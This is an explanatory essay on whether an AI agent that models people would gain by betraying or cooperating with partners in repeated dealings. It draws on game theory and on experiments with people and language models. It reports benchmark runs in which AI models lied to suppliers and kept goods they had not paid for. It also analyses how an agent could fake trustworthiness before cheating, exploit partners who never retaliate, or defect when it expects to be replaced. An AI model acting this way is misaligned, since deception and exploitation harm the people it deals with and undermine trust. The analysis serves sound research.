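# Whether an AI agent that models people would gain more by defecting than by cooperating in repeated dealings

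## What the question means in a repeated game

In a repeated game, the same players play the same game many times and can react to what happened in earlier rounds. Economists and computer scientists use repeated games to study dealings in which one party could gain now by betraying the other but expects to meet them again, as a buyer and a supplier do. An AI agent that models the person it deals with can try to predict which betrayals that person would punish. This ability could make betrayal more profitable, but it could also show the agent that it would lose more from betrayal than it would gain.

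Suppose a software agent buys stock for a shop from the same wholesaler every week. The wholesaler has promised to send fresh goods, and the agent has promised to pay the full invoice. The wholesaler could break its promise by including goods close to their sell-by date, and the agent could break its promise by inventing a complaint and paying less. Each has to decide before seeing what the other has done. Keeping the promise is cooperation, and breaking it is defection, which benefits the defector at the partner's expense in that round, whatever the partner does.

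### A single round

Game theorists call this structure the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Four payoffs define it, and Menon, Sasidevan and Sinha (2019), in *Is Life … just Spin and Games?*, give them their usual names. T is the temptation to defect against a partner who cooperates, R the reward for mutual cooperation, P the penalty when both defect, and S the "sucker's payoff" of a player who cooperates and meets defection. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, an experiment in which people played for money against a language model, set T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0. With those numbers the weekly order looks like this, the agent's points first:

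| | Wholesaler cooperates | Wholesaler defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 30, 30 | 0, 37 |
| **Agent defects** | 37, 0 | 17, 17 |

The agent earns 7 points more by defecting if the wholesaler cooperates, and 17 points more if the wholesaler defects. Defection therefore dominates cooperation, meaning that it earns more whatever the partner does. If the agent predicts that the wholesaler will cooperate with probability p, cooperation earns 30p on average and defection earns 17 + 20p. Defection leads by 17 − 10p, which is positive for every p between 0 and 1. In a single round, the forecast doesn't help the agent, because no value of p would change its choice.

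A best response is the strategy that earns the most given the other player's strategy, or given a belief about the other player. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every player's strategy is a best response to the others. The single-round prisoner's dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, which leaves both sides with 17 points instead of the 30 they would get from mutual cooperation.

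### Many rounds

People do not always play the equilibrium. When Flood and Dresher had two colleagues, Armen Alchian and John Williams, play a hundred rounds, the pair often cooperated. John Nash, the mathematician the equilibrium is named after, responded that rational play in the repeated game can differ from rational play in a single round.

The answer can differ in a repeated game because each player chooses a strategy, a rule that gives an action for every possible history of play, rather than a single action. Four strategies recur throughout the literature. *Always cooperate* and *always defect* ignore the history. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last action. Anatol Rapoport submitted it to the two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, and it won both. *Grim trigger* cooperates until the partner defects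 once, then defects in every round after that.

To compare them, the agent needs to know how long the dealings may last. Anwar and Georgalos set the continuation probability, the chance δ that another round follows the present one, at 0.8. A relationship then lasts five rounds on average, one for certain and four more in expectation. Over that span the agent can expect these totals:

| Wholesaler's strategy | Agent cooperates every week | Agent defects every week |
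|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 150 | 185 |
| Tit-for-tat | 150 | 105 |
| Grim trigger | 150 | 105 |
| Always defect | 0 | 85 |

Constant defection is no longer the better choice in every row. Against tit-for-tat or grim trigger, it earns 37 points in the first week and 17 a week from then on. An agent that defects against tit-for-tat only in the first week, then cooperates, can expect 133 points. It gets 37 in the first week, nothing in the week of retaliation, and 30 a week after that. Grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection, so the agent can then do no better than keep defecting and finish with 105.

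This works only if the players do not know which round is the last. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models in games of this kind, calls this condition crucial. If both players know that a round is the last, neither can be punished later for defecting, so both defect. In the round before it, they then have no future cooperation to protect, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

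Repetition makes cooperation possible but not certain. In this game, two players using grim trigger are in equilibrium if δ is at least 0.35, but two players who always defect are in equilibrium at any δ. Anwar and Georgalos point out that which equilibrium the players reach depends on what each expects the other to do. The agent's choice therefore depends on its forecast of the other player, which was useless in a single round.

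### What an opponent model predicts

An opponent model is an agent's estimate of how another player will act, learn or respond. The other player need not be an adversary, since the word "opponent" comes from early work on chess and similar games. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017), a survey of the field, describes such a model as a function that takes in some part of the history of play and returns a prediction about the other player, such as its next action, class of behaviour or goal.

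The simplest models predict actions. One of the oldest methods, fictitious play, dates from 1951. It counts how often the other player has chosen each action and uses the frequencies as the forecast. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, these counts can't show how a partner would respond to a first defection. A wholesaler who has sent fresh goods for forty weeks may always cooperate or may be playing grim trigger, and the counts are the same because the two act alike until somebody defects. An agent that plans one round at a time from the counts will defect anyway, since defection has the higher one-round payoff at every value of p, and will find out which kind of wholesaler it had only afterwards. A useful model has to predict the partner's action after a given history, including histories that have not happened yet, such as the week after a first short payment. Researchers face the same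 difficulty. Where Anwar and Georgalos's participants cooperated almost all the time, the record of play was not enough to cleanly separate unconditional cooperators from those who would have retaliated.

A more demanding model predicts how the partner adapts. Tit-for-tat follows a fixed rule for responding to the agent, but people change their rules. A wholesaler may let two invented complaints pass, then ask for payment in advance, then drop the customer. Albrecht and Stone report that early methods assumed fixed behaviour because tracking a player who changes adds considerable complexity, and that more of the later methods allow for some adaptation. An agent that ignores adaptation will keep expecting its partner to be patient after its own conduct has used up that patience.

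The models that are hardest to build predict what the partner believes about the agent. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to infer another's beliefs, aims and reasoning, including what they think about oneself. The wholesaler decides what to ship partly by guessing what sort of customer the agent is. An agent that can track that guess could pay promptly for months to seem trustworthy, then cheat on one very large order. It could also predict how much a single underpayment would damage a reputation that took months to build.

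The regress has no natural end, since the wholesaler may be thinking about what the agent thinks the wholesaler thinks. Menon and colleagues give the example of a goalkeeper and a penalty taker, each trying to work out what the other expects. They call one way of ending the regress the co-action solution. They argue that if both players are rational and each knows it, they will arrive at the same strategy however they reason, so each should calculate as if the other will cooperate with the same probability p as they do. With the payoffs above, a player then expects 10p² + 3p + 17 points, which rises from 17 at p = 0 to 30 at p = 1, so the player should cooperate even in a single round. The conclusion follows if the two players reason alike, but there seems little reason to expect that of a purchasing agent and a person running a warehouse. The argument also requires the players to be in symmetric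 positions, and they are not if the agent predicts the person much better than the person predicts it.

### Two hypotheses

On one view, modelling raises the return to defection. A buyer who cannot tell wholesalers apart risks provoking some of them by cheating, but a buyer with a good model can cheat only the patient ones. Menon and colleagues call a population in which everyone cooperates "a lucrative target" for a player willing to defect. Similarly, Albrecht and Stone recount that researchers took up opponent modelling in games such as chess partly because real players have weaknesses, and a program that models those weaknesses can do better than one that prepares for a perfect adversary.

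On the opposite view, modelling raises the return to cooperation. An agent with no model, or with one that only counts actions, sees the 7 extra points from defecting this week. An agent that foresees retaliation also sees that it would earn 17 points instead of 30 in every week that follows, a loss of 13 each time. It would keep its promises to protect those future points.

Modelling its partners can lead an agent to defect more or to cooperate more, depending on how many partners would retaliate and what the agent would have done without the model. Suppose that half of all wholesalers always cooperate and half play grim trigger. A buyer who always cooperates earns 150 points per relationship. A buyer who always defects earns 185 from the unconditional cooperators and 105 from the rest, an average of 145. A buyer who knows which wholesaler is which defects only against the unconditional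 cooperators and averages 167.5. That is 17.5 points more than the buyer who always cooperates, all gained by defecting against wholesalers who never retaliate. It is also 22.5 points more than the buyer who always defects, all gained by cooperating with wholesalers who would retaliate.

The example favours the modelling buyer. The buyer gets perfect knowledge without effort or expense, its victims never learn, and wholesalers do not talk to one another. The example also leaves out strategies between honesty and open betrayal, such as extortion, in which a player rewards the partner's cooperation just enough to sustain it while taking the larger share of the gain.

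### What pays, what training produces, what an agent values

An agent won't necessarily choose the strategy that earns the most points in a calculation like the one above. It may have learned a different strategy, or it may want something other than points.

Training searches for behaviour that scores well, and the behaviour it finds depends on the setting. Tewolde and colleagues conclude from earlier research on learning agents that optimisation on single-round dilemmas tends to produce defection, and every language model they tested defected throughout the single-round games. They then changed the games, for instance by repeating them or by letting players see a partner's past conduct, and simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common. Under those conditions, selection for higher earnings increased cooperation. Learning programs can still cooperate differently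 from people. Anwar and Georgalos report that Kasberger and co-workers compared people with Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a running estimate of what each action earns in each situation. The programs responded to the same economic factors as people did, but they cooperated less when cooperation was risky and rarely settled on grim trigger.

An agent's values change the payoffs of the game. If the purchasing agent cares about the wholesaler's points as much as its own, mutual cooperation is worth 60 to it, one-sided defection in either direction 37, and mutual defection 34. Cooperation is then its best choice even in a single round, whatever it expects the wholesaler to do. *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) reports an early test of how much a stated aim can change a language model's behaviour. Copies of a GPT model played five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma under instructions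 to be either selfish or fair. Two selfish players cooperated less than 10% of the time. The fair player almost always cooperated in the first round, but after a partner defected, it was slightly less likely to cooperate than the selfish player.

In practice the three are hard to separate. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a test that comes close to the wholesaler example, a language model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on the money in the bank at the end. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 per soda and told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00. The second supplier matched the invented price, so Claude gained from the lie in that exchange. The effect of lying over the whole year is less clear. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, which lied to suppliers and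 kept goods it had never paid for, averaged $14,428. GPT-6 Astra, also from OpenAI, averaged $15,515, the most of any model in the comparison, and according to Andon Labs it never lied. Claude Opus 5.5 lied and averaged $9,235. By contrast, Andon Labs' earlier *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that a model behaved better than its predecessors and earned less. All these models had the same goal, to make as much money as possible, but they differ in skill as well as honesty, so comparing their bank balances doesn't show how much any of them gained or lost by lying. Measuring that would require testing the same agent and varying only whether it keeps its word.

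## How expected future dealings make defection costly

In a repeated game, the prospect of retaliation can give even an agent that wants only points a reason to cooperate. How strong that reason is depends on the probability δ that the game continues and on what the agent expects its partner to do.

### The threshold

Suppose that the wholesaler plays grim trigger and that both sides have cooperated so far. An agent that goes on cooperating earns R this week, R next week with probability δ, R the week after with probability δ², and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). An agent that defects earns T this week. From then on the wholesaler always defects, the agent can do no better than defect too, and each further week brings P. Defection is therefore worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

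R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

For the weekly order, with T = 37, R = 30 and P = 17, the threshold is 7/20, the 0.35 mentioned earlier. At that value, the agent can expect an average of about 0.54 more weeks. Defecting loses it 13 points (30 − 17) in each later week, so the expected loss is 7 points, which equals the immediate gain (37 − 30). Delaying defection doesn't change this calculation, because the chance of another week is the same in week 20 as in week 1.

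*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of laboratory experiments, notes that grim trigger is the strongest possible punishment for defection. So if δ is below 0.35, no threat can sustain mutual cooperation in this game.

The calculation assumes that the agent knows it faces grim trigger. A more realistic agent is unsure, and might think that the wholesaler plays either grim trigger or always defect. At δ = 0.8, an agent playing grim trigger expects 150 points against grim trigger and 68 against always defect, while an agent that always defects expects 105 and 85. Cooperation therefore has the higher expected payoff if the agent puts a probability of at least 27% on grim trigger. At δ = 0.5, that probability must be at least 74%. Game theorists call cooperation *risk dominant* when a probability of 50% or less is enough. In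 this game, that requires δ to be at least 0.65. Between 0.35 and 0.65, cooperation is possible in equilibrium, but an agent with a vague opponent model has good reason to avoid it.

### The folk theorem

Mutual cooperation is only one of the outcomes that repetition makes possible. In the weekly order, either player can guarantee itself 17 points a week by always defecting, and the other can hold it to 17 by doing the same. By the folk theorem, any achievable pattern of play that gives both players more than this guaranteed minimum on average can be an equilibrium if they care enough about the future.

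The pattern can be unfair. Suppose the agent invents a complaint every third week and otherwise pays in full, while the wholesaler always sends fresh goods. The agent averages 32.3 points and the wholesaler 20, which is still more than 17. If both would respond to any departure from this pattern by defecting permanently, the pattern is an equilibrium at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.8 it is not, because the wholesaler would do better by cheating first, in the week before an expected underpayment.

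A threat of punishment deters only if the punisher would want to carry it out. In the prisoner's dilemma the punisher would, because mutual defection is already an equilibrium of the single round. Once each player expects the other to defect, neither gains by cooperating alone. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that in two-player games the players can punish each other for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the agreed pattern, rather than punishing forever.

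The economist Jean Tirole, whom Dal Bó and Fréchette quote, called the multiplicity of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". The theorem does not determine which of these equilibria the players will reach, and mutual defection is still among them however large δ is.

### A known last round

The prospect of future dealings no longer discourages defection if both sides know when those dealings will end. Each expects the other to defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this argument backward induction. In a contract for exactly ten weekly orders, both sides would therefore defect every week and end with 170 points each, instead of the 300 each would get by cooperating throughout.

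The argument assumes not only that both players are rational but also that, in week 1, the agent is sure the wholesaler will reason correctly in every later week, sure that the wholesaler is equally sure of the agent, and so on. It also requires certainty about the end date. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, a theoretical paper on games whose length is not common knowledge, shows that a very small doubt about the length is enough to make cooperation possible again, even if both players always know the number of rounds to within one.

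When people know how many rounds a game will last, their cooperation tends to collapse near the end, whereas backward induction predicts that they will defect from the first round whatever the payoffs. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) combined earlier experiments with a new one and found that the parameters of the game had a significant effect on how much people cooperated at the start.

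### Doubt about the partner's type

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) offers an explanation that keeps the players rational. In its main model, one player thinks there is a small chance that the other can play only tit-for-tat. Suppose the wholesaler has this doubt about the agent, but the agent is in fact calculating and wants only points.

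If the agent defected unprovoked, the wholesaler would know that it was not playing tit-for-tat. Backward induction would then apply, and both would defect for the rest of the contract. While many weeks remain, the agent would lose far more from this than the 7 points it gained by defecting, so a calculating agent imitates tit-for-tat. The wholesaler can work this out, so it expects either kind of agent to cooperate while the end is far off, and has reason to cooperate too.

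Suppose that in a ten-week contract the wholesaler puts a 60% probability on the agent playing tit-for-tat. In one equilibrium, the wholesaler and the calculating agent both cooperate for eight weeks. The agent defects in week 9, and the wholesaler defects in week 10 whichever kind of agent it faces. Because the calculating agent foresees the wholesaler's defection, it has no reason to keep cooperating in week 9. The wholesaler knows the agent may defect that week but still cooperates, because doing so gives it 47 expected points over the last two weeks, against 46 if it defects in week 9. The calculating agent finishes with 294 points, compared with 170 for ten weeks of mutual defection.

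A 60% doubt is large, but Kreps and colleagues prove that any positive probability is enough to sustain cooperation if the game is long enough. This is because the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on the size of the doubt, not on the length of the game. If the wholesaler's doubt is 10%, their formula implies that the calculating agent is certain to play tit-for-tat while more than about 85 weeks remain. The limit is loose. In one case it allows defection in the last ten rounds, where Kreps and colleagues would expect it only in the final round.

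Until the agent's first defection becomes possible, the wholesaler learns nothing from its good conduct, because both kinds of agent would behave the same way. Cooperation can continue even if the wholesaler is not fooled. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which the wholesaler knows that the agent is calculating, but the agent is not sure that the wholesaler knows. The agent still imitates tit-for-tat, and the wholesaler pretends to believe it, because both profit from the pretence.

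The result depends on what kind of partner the players suspect they might have. Fudenberg and Maskin show that equally small doubts about other kinds of irrational player can support any outcome the folk theorem allows. But tit-for-tat is a natural strategy to suspect. Andreoni and Miller tested the model of Kreps and colleagues in the laboratory and reported, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, that it appeared to predict behaviour well.

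### How people respond to the chance of another round

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the data from 15 papers in which people played the prisoner's dilemma for money, most of them with a random ending. The data cover 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. Each participant played several repeated games, usually with a new partner each time, and so could learn from experience. The table gives the share of people who cooperate in the first round, as estimated from these data for one set of payoffs:

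| Continuation probability | First repeated game | Seventh | Fifteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

People new to repeated games hardly cooperate more when the chance of another round is higher. By their fifteenth game, raising that chance from about a tenth to about nine tenths increases cooperation by 61 percentage points. This explains why experiments in the 1970s and 1980s, which gave people only one repeated game under each condition, found weak effects. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó compared games that ended at random with games of a known length equal to the random games' expected length. People cooperated more when the ending was random.

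The theoretical threshold is a poor guide to how much people will cooperate. In the seventh game, 14% of people opened with cooperation where δ was too low to sustain it, and 49% did so where δ was high enough. Risk dominance, which allows for doubt about the partner, is a somewhat better guide. Where cooperation was not risk dominant, 16% cooperated, compared with 56% where it was. But in two experiments where cooperation was risk dominant and δ was 0.875, 86% cooperated in one and only about a third in the other. The experiments differed mainly in how much a player lost by cooperating with a defector. People also carried expectations from one partner to the next, and were 12 percentage points more likely to open with cooperation towards a new partner if the previous one had done so.

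The survey estimates that most people in 15 of 17 experimental conditions used one of three strategies (always defect, grim trigger or tit-for-tat). The estimated share who always cooperated was 24% in one condition and 8% or less in the other sixteen. In the earlier example, half of the wholesalers always cooperated, and the well-informed buyer gained by defecting only against them. If 5% of wholesalers always cooperate and the rest play grim trigger, that buyer's advantage over a buyer who always cooperates falls from 17.5 points per relationship to 1.75.

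### Measured intelligence and cooperation

A capable player may be better at foreseeing the later losses from a betrayal, or better at finding a way to betray without losing anything later. The closest human evidence comes from Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. They gave university students a Raven test, in which people complete abstract patterns, and then put them in sessions with others who had similar scores, without telling them how they had been sorted. In total, 792 people took part across all versions of the experiment.

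In the prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.75, the high-scoring and low-scoring groups began with similar rates of cooperation. The rate then rose to between 80 and 90% in the high-scoring groups and stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring groups. When Proto and colleagues lowered δ to 0.5, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session. The high scorers cooperated much more than the low scorers only when future rounds counted for more, so the difference was not simply that they were nicer people.

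The difference seems to come from mistakes. Low scorers more often defected right after both players had cooperated. Proto and colleagues liken this to *goal neglect*, in which a person can state a rule but fails to apply it. Such slips provoke retaliation, so small differences in error rates grew into large differences in cooperation. In games where defecting brought no immediate gain, the two groups hardly differed once they had settled on a pattern.

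Players who scored high on intelligence tests showed little sign of exploiting low scorers. In sessions that mixed the two, cooperation rose over time and their earnings converged. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2022) report in *Intelligence, Errors, and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that low scorers did better in mixed groups than among other low scorers, while high scorers did worse than among other high scorers. Those players did not know their partners' scores. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that revealing the scores reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because high scorers trusted lower-ability partners less.

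These results give limited support to the view that capability favours cooperation. Defection was unattractive in this game because it gained a player 2 points and put 23 points at risk in every later round, so the threshold for cooperation was only 0.08. The participants were students, whose abilities differ far less than those of a person and an AI agent might. The high scorers were better at sticking to a good strategy, but nobody tested whether they could pick out partners who would never retaliate, the skill that would let them gain by defecting.

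### The time horizon of an artificial agent

For an AI agent, the effective value of δ depends largely on decisions by the people who build and run it. The experiments above did not vary those decisions, so their effects must be inferred from the threshold.

Training can affect whether an agent takes future dealings into account. Reinforcement learning strengthens actions that lead to reward. If the reward stops at the end of each training episode and an episode covers a single order, defecting earns 37 points and cooperating earns 30, so training favours defection even if a real wholesaler would remember it. If an episode covers a year of orders, the wholesaler's retaliation lowers the agent's score, and training can favour cooperation, except perhaps in the last few weeks. Developers can also give later rewards less weight, which makes defection more attractive. If the chance of another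 week is 0.8 and the agent gives next week's points less than 44% of the weight of this week's, the effective δ falls below 0.35. It is less clear how far such habits carry over to deployment. A language model trained on short tasks may still reason sensibly about next year's supply if instructed to.

An agent that starts each week without a record of the last one still suffers when the wholesaler retaliates, but it can't connect the retaliation with anything it did. It also can't play tit-for-tat or grim trigger, so a wholesaler who notices can cheat it freely. In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, the language model could see the history of the current repeated game. But the researchers reset the model before the next game and did not tell it how many games there would be, so it could not know of any dealings beyond the current game.

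The prospect of being replaced matters only if the agent cares whether it collects the later points itself. A shop may switch to a new model next month and keep the same account with the wholesaler. An agent that wants the shop to prosper loses nothing from the switch, because its successor inherits the wholesaler's goodwill. An agent that counts only the points earned during its own service should multiply the chance of another week by the chance that it will still be in use. If the chance of another week is 80%, it would prefer to defect once it thought its chance of still being in use was below about 44%. This threshold assumes that the wholesaler's power to punish stays constant, but that power may weaken if the shop comes to depend on the wholesaler less.

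A fixed retirement date would bring back the problem of the last round if the agent ignores what happens to the shop afterwards. A vague date would do less harm, because uncertainty about when the dealings will end is enough to make cooperation possible. Both effects depend on the agent taking the date into account, and language models vary in how much they do this. In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) told models from 2024 and 2025 the probability that the game would end after each round, which ranged from 1% to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated less as that probability rose, but Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 did not change their strategies.

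## How people play repeated games against machines

How much an agent loses by defecting depends on how its partner reacts. The experiments described so far mostly measured how people react to other people, and people may react differently to a machine.

### What an accurate model would contain

A simple model of a person in the repeated prisoner's dilemma consists of five probabilities. The first is the probability that the person cooperates in the first round. The others are the probabilities that the person cooperates after each possible result of the previous round: both cooperated, only the partner defected, only the person defected, or both defected. Game theorists call a strategy of this form *memory-one*. In that order, always cooperate is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), tit-for-tat is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0) and grim trigger is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). These three strategies differ only in what follows a defection.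 A purchasing agent considering an underpayment most needs to know the third number, the probability that the wholesaler still sends fresh goods the week after.

An agent that knows only the average chance of forgiveness across a population can't tell whether a wholesaler who forgives one underpayment will forgive the next. In the earlier example, half of all wholesalers always cooperate and half play grim trigger. The average chance of forgiveness after one underpayment is then 50%, but a wholesaler who forgives one will forgive them all. If instead every wholesaler forgives each underpayment with a probability of 50%, the average is the same, but the next underpayment is as risky as the last.

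People also cooperate less when their partners keep changing. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) uses earlier data on people who played 100 rounds. Those who kept the same partner cooperated 56% of the time, while those whose partners kept changing cooperated 28.5% of the time. Gao and Raffo then told five small open language models to play as a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy. None showed a comparable drop, and two cooperated more when partners changed. An agent that relied on one of these models to predict people would often be wrong, though larger models may well do better.

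### People playing GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos ran their experiment in Lancaster and Birmingham between March and June 2026. Each of the 234 participants played seven repeated games with the payoffs and continuation probability of the weekly order. In three of the four conditions the partner was GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, as stated in the instructions. Of these participants, 54 could not exchange messages with the model, 72 chatted with it once before each game, and 54 did so before every round. The remaining 54 played against one another and chatted before every round. One game, drawn at random, counted for payment at 8 pence a point, so a participant could gain at most 56 pence in a round by defecting on a cooperating partner.

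People playing GPT-5.2 without chat cooperated in 49% of rounds. A single exchange before the game raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it only to 85%. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in roughly 90% or more of games in every condition, so the difference came from the people. When people could chat with a human partner before every round, they cooperated in 76% of rounds, about 8 percentage points less than with the AI. This gap was just short of conventional statistical significance, and it shrank to 3 points in the last three games.

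Anwar and Georgalos then estimated which mix of six strategies would best account for people's choices. Their method assumes that a person follows one strategy but makes a mistake in each round with probability γ. If m of the person's choices match a strategy and n do not, that strategy gives the whole record a probability of (1 − γ)ᵐγⁿ. Besides the four familiar strategies, the list contains *win-stay lose-shift*, which repeats the last action after a good result and switches after a bad one, and a trigger strategy that punishes for two rounds. The estimated shares of people using each strategy were:

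| Strategy | AI, no chat | AI, one chat | AI, chat every round | Human, chat every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 5% | 12% | 21% | 8% |
| Two-round punishment | 0% | 8% | 21% | 5% |

When players could chat before every round, their most common strategy was unconditional cooperation towards the AI and tit-for-tat towards a human. The 40% share of unconditional cooperators is far higher than in almost all the human experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette surveyed.

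Anwar and Georgalos warn that unconditional cooperators are hard to tell from conditional ones, and this is hardest where people chatted with the AI. If both players cooperate for ten rounds and γ is 0.1, the person's record has the same probability, 0.9¹⁰ or about 35%, under always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger. The rounds that help tell these strategies apart are those that follow a defection, and they made up 16% of play when people chatted with the AI before every round, compared with 28.5% when they chatted with a human. The 40% figure has a standard error of 12 points, and its difference from the 15% towards humans is not significant at the 5% level. The disappearance of tit-for-tat is better supported. Even if the estimates are right, 54% of the people in this condition used a strategy that punishes a defection for at least one round.

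The data contain little direct evidence of how people react when a machine defects against them unprovoked, because this rarely happened. The reported rates imply that GPT-5.2 defected first in about 20 of the 882 games with chat. When people could chat with the model before every round, they let its defections go unpunished in 68% of cases. But in this condition people had defected first in 95% of the games where cooperation broke down, so many of the defections they let pass may have been retaliation for their own. People who let retaliation pass might still punish a defection they had not provoked.

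Anwar and Georgalos studied threats in repeated games, but their results mainly describe GPT-5.2 rather than people. They report that players carried out their threats to punish in only half of the 108 cases where the partner had actually defected, and they describe the threats as largely bluff. This figure combines people with the model. In the condition concerned, 64% of the model's contributions to a chat contained a threat, compared with 1.6% of people's, so people made only about 14 of the roughly 560 threats. People who chatted with one another made none. An agent can therefore learn very little from the figure about whether to believe a wholesaler who threatens to stop deliveries.

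### Exploiting a cooperative machine

Other experiments have found a *machine penalty*, meaning that people cooperate less with a machine than with a person. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments that tested whether people do this because they expect machines to be selfish or because they are more willing to take advantage of machines. Each game lasted a single round, so neither player could retaliate later. The AI's choices imitated those that people make in the same games.

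In the prisoner's dilemma, 49% of participants cooperated with a human and 36% with the AI. The share who expected the other player to cooperate did not differ significantly between the human (59%) and the AI (52%). Among those who expected cooperation, 71% cooperated with the human but only 54% with the AI.

The gap was wider when people already knew that their partner had cooperated. In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or leave the decision to the second player, who chooses between 70 points each and taking 100 while the first player gets nothing. Among second players who were left the decision, 75% chose the equal split if the first player was human, compared with 34% if it was an AI. A wholesaler that a software agent has paid in advance is in a similar position before shipping the goods.

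Karpus and colleagues also used a game called Stag Hunt to check whether people simply wanted to beat the machine. In this game, a player who defects on a cooperative partner scores more than the partner but less than if both had cooperated. People cooperated with the AI almost as often as with a human (80% against 86%, not a significant difference). They took advantage of the AI when doing so earned them more points. In a separate game, people who exploited a partner's kindness reported much less guilt if the partner was an AI.

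In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) had people play single-round and finitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas, either with other people or with an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a human. In the repeated games, people were less likely to cooperate with the artificial agent than with other people. They also compared players' decisions with their beliefs to identify those who defected while expecting their partner to cooperate. Their results suggest that people do this more readily to an artificial agent, even when a human stands to lose from it.

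In the single-round games, however, they found no difference between the two kinds of partner, which conflicts with Karpus and colleagues' results. One possible reason is that their own agent represented a particular human. In some of Karpus and colleagues' experiments, the AI earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it in the trust game, but people may sympathize less with an institution than with a person. This doesn't explain the lower cooperation in the repeated games, where the agent also represented a human.

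The penalty varies by country. Deroy, who co-wrote *Algorithm exploitation*, and other colleagues later compared the United States with Japan in two games. Participants in the United States cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with humans, while participants in Japan cooperated equally with both and felt the same about exploiting a cooperative partner whether it was human or artificial. A model built from American data could therefore wrongly predict that Japanese customers would exploit an AI agent.

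People can also cooperate less when a machine is only advising the people they deal with. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, studied groups whose members contribute to a common fund that benefits them all. Participants who could not use AI themselves contributed less when they were told that others in their group might consult it. They also felt more distant from the others and thought that people expected less of them. Yet the share of conditional cooperators stayed largely the same. People still matched what others did but started from a lower expectation, so an agent should not mistake a cautious first move for a refusal to cooperate.

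### Why the results differ

Communication explains part of the difference. *Cooperating with Machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2017) introduces S#, a learning algorithm that can exchange simple prewritten messages with its partner. S# has a set of ready-made strategies and a target for how much to earn per round. It considers only the strategies that could meet the target, and prefers those that fit its partner's latest proposal. It follows one strategy for several rounds, announcing its plans in messages, and then adjusts the target based on what it has earned.

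In the final study, 66 people played three different repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, without knowing whether their partner was human or the algorithm S#. When they could not send messages, they seldom established cooperation with S# or with one another. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation in both cases. S# cooperated with people without using a complex opponent model or reasoning about what they thought of it.

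Crandall and colleagues found that once both sides had cooperated for a few rounds, S# normally continued, but many people stopped cooperating. Those who did almost always earned less as a result. But they were not necessarily good judges of their partners, and a player who could predict retaliation might have chosen better moments to defect.

Crandall and colleagues hid the partner's identity, which may have helped S#. Karpus and colleagues cite later work in which cooperation collapsed as soon as people knew they were playing a machine. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, people knew this from the start but still cooperated once they could chat. A conversation in ordinary language may reassure people more than a menu of fixed messages does, but no experiment described here compares the two directly.

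It also matters whether the machine keeps its word. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2023), about 60% to 80% of participants committed to cooperating and then did so when their partner proposed cooperation and kept to it, with similar figures for human and AI partners. But the machine may not need to be perfectly reliable. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), 1,152 people played with AI agents that had a selfish, a cooperative or a fair persona. Only the fair agents received as much cooperation as human partners did, even though they sometimes broke promises they had made before the game. People cooperated less with the cooperative agents, which fits the finding that people exploit benevolent machines. GPT-5.2 may have been closer to a fair partner than to a purely cooperative one, since tit-for-tat describes its play best.

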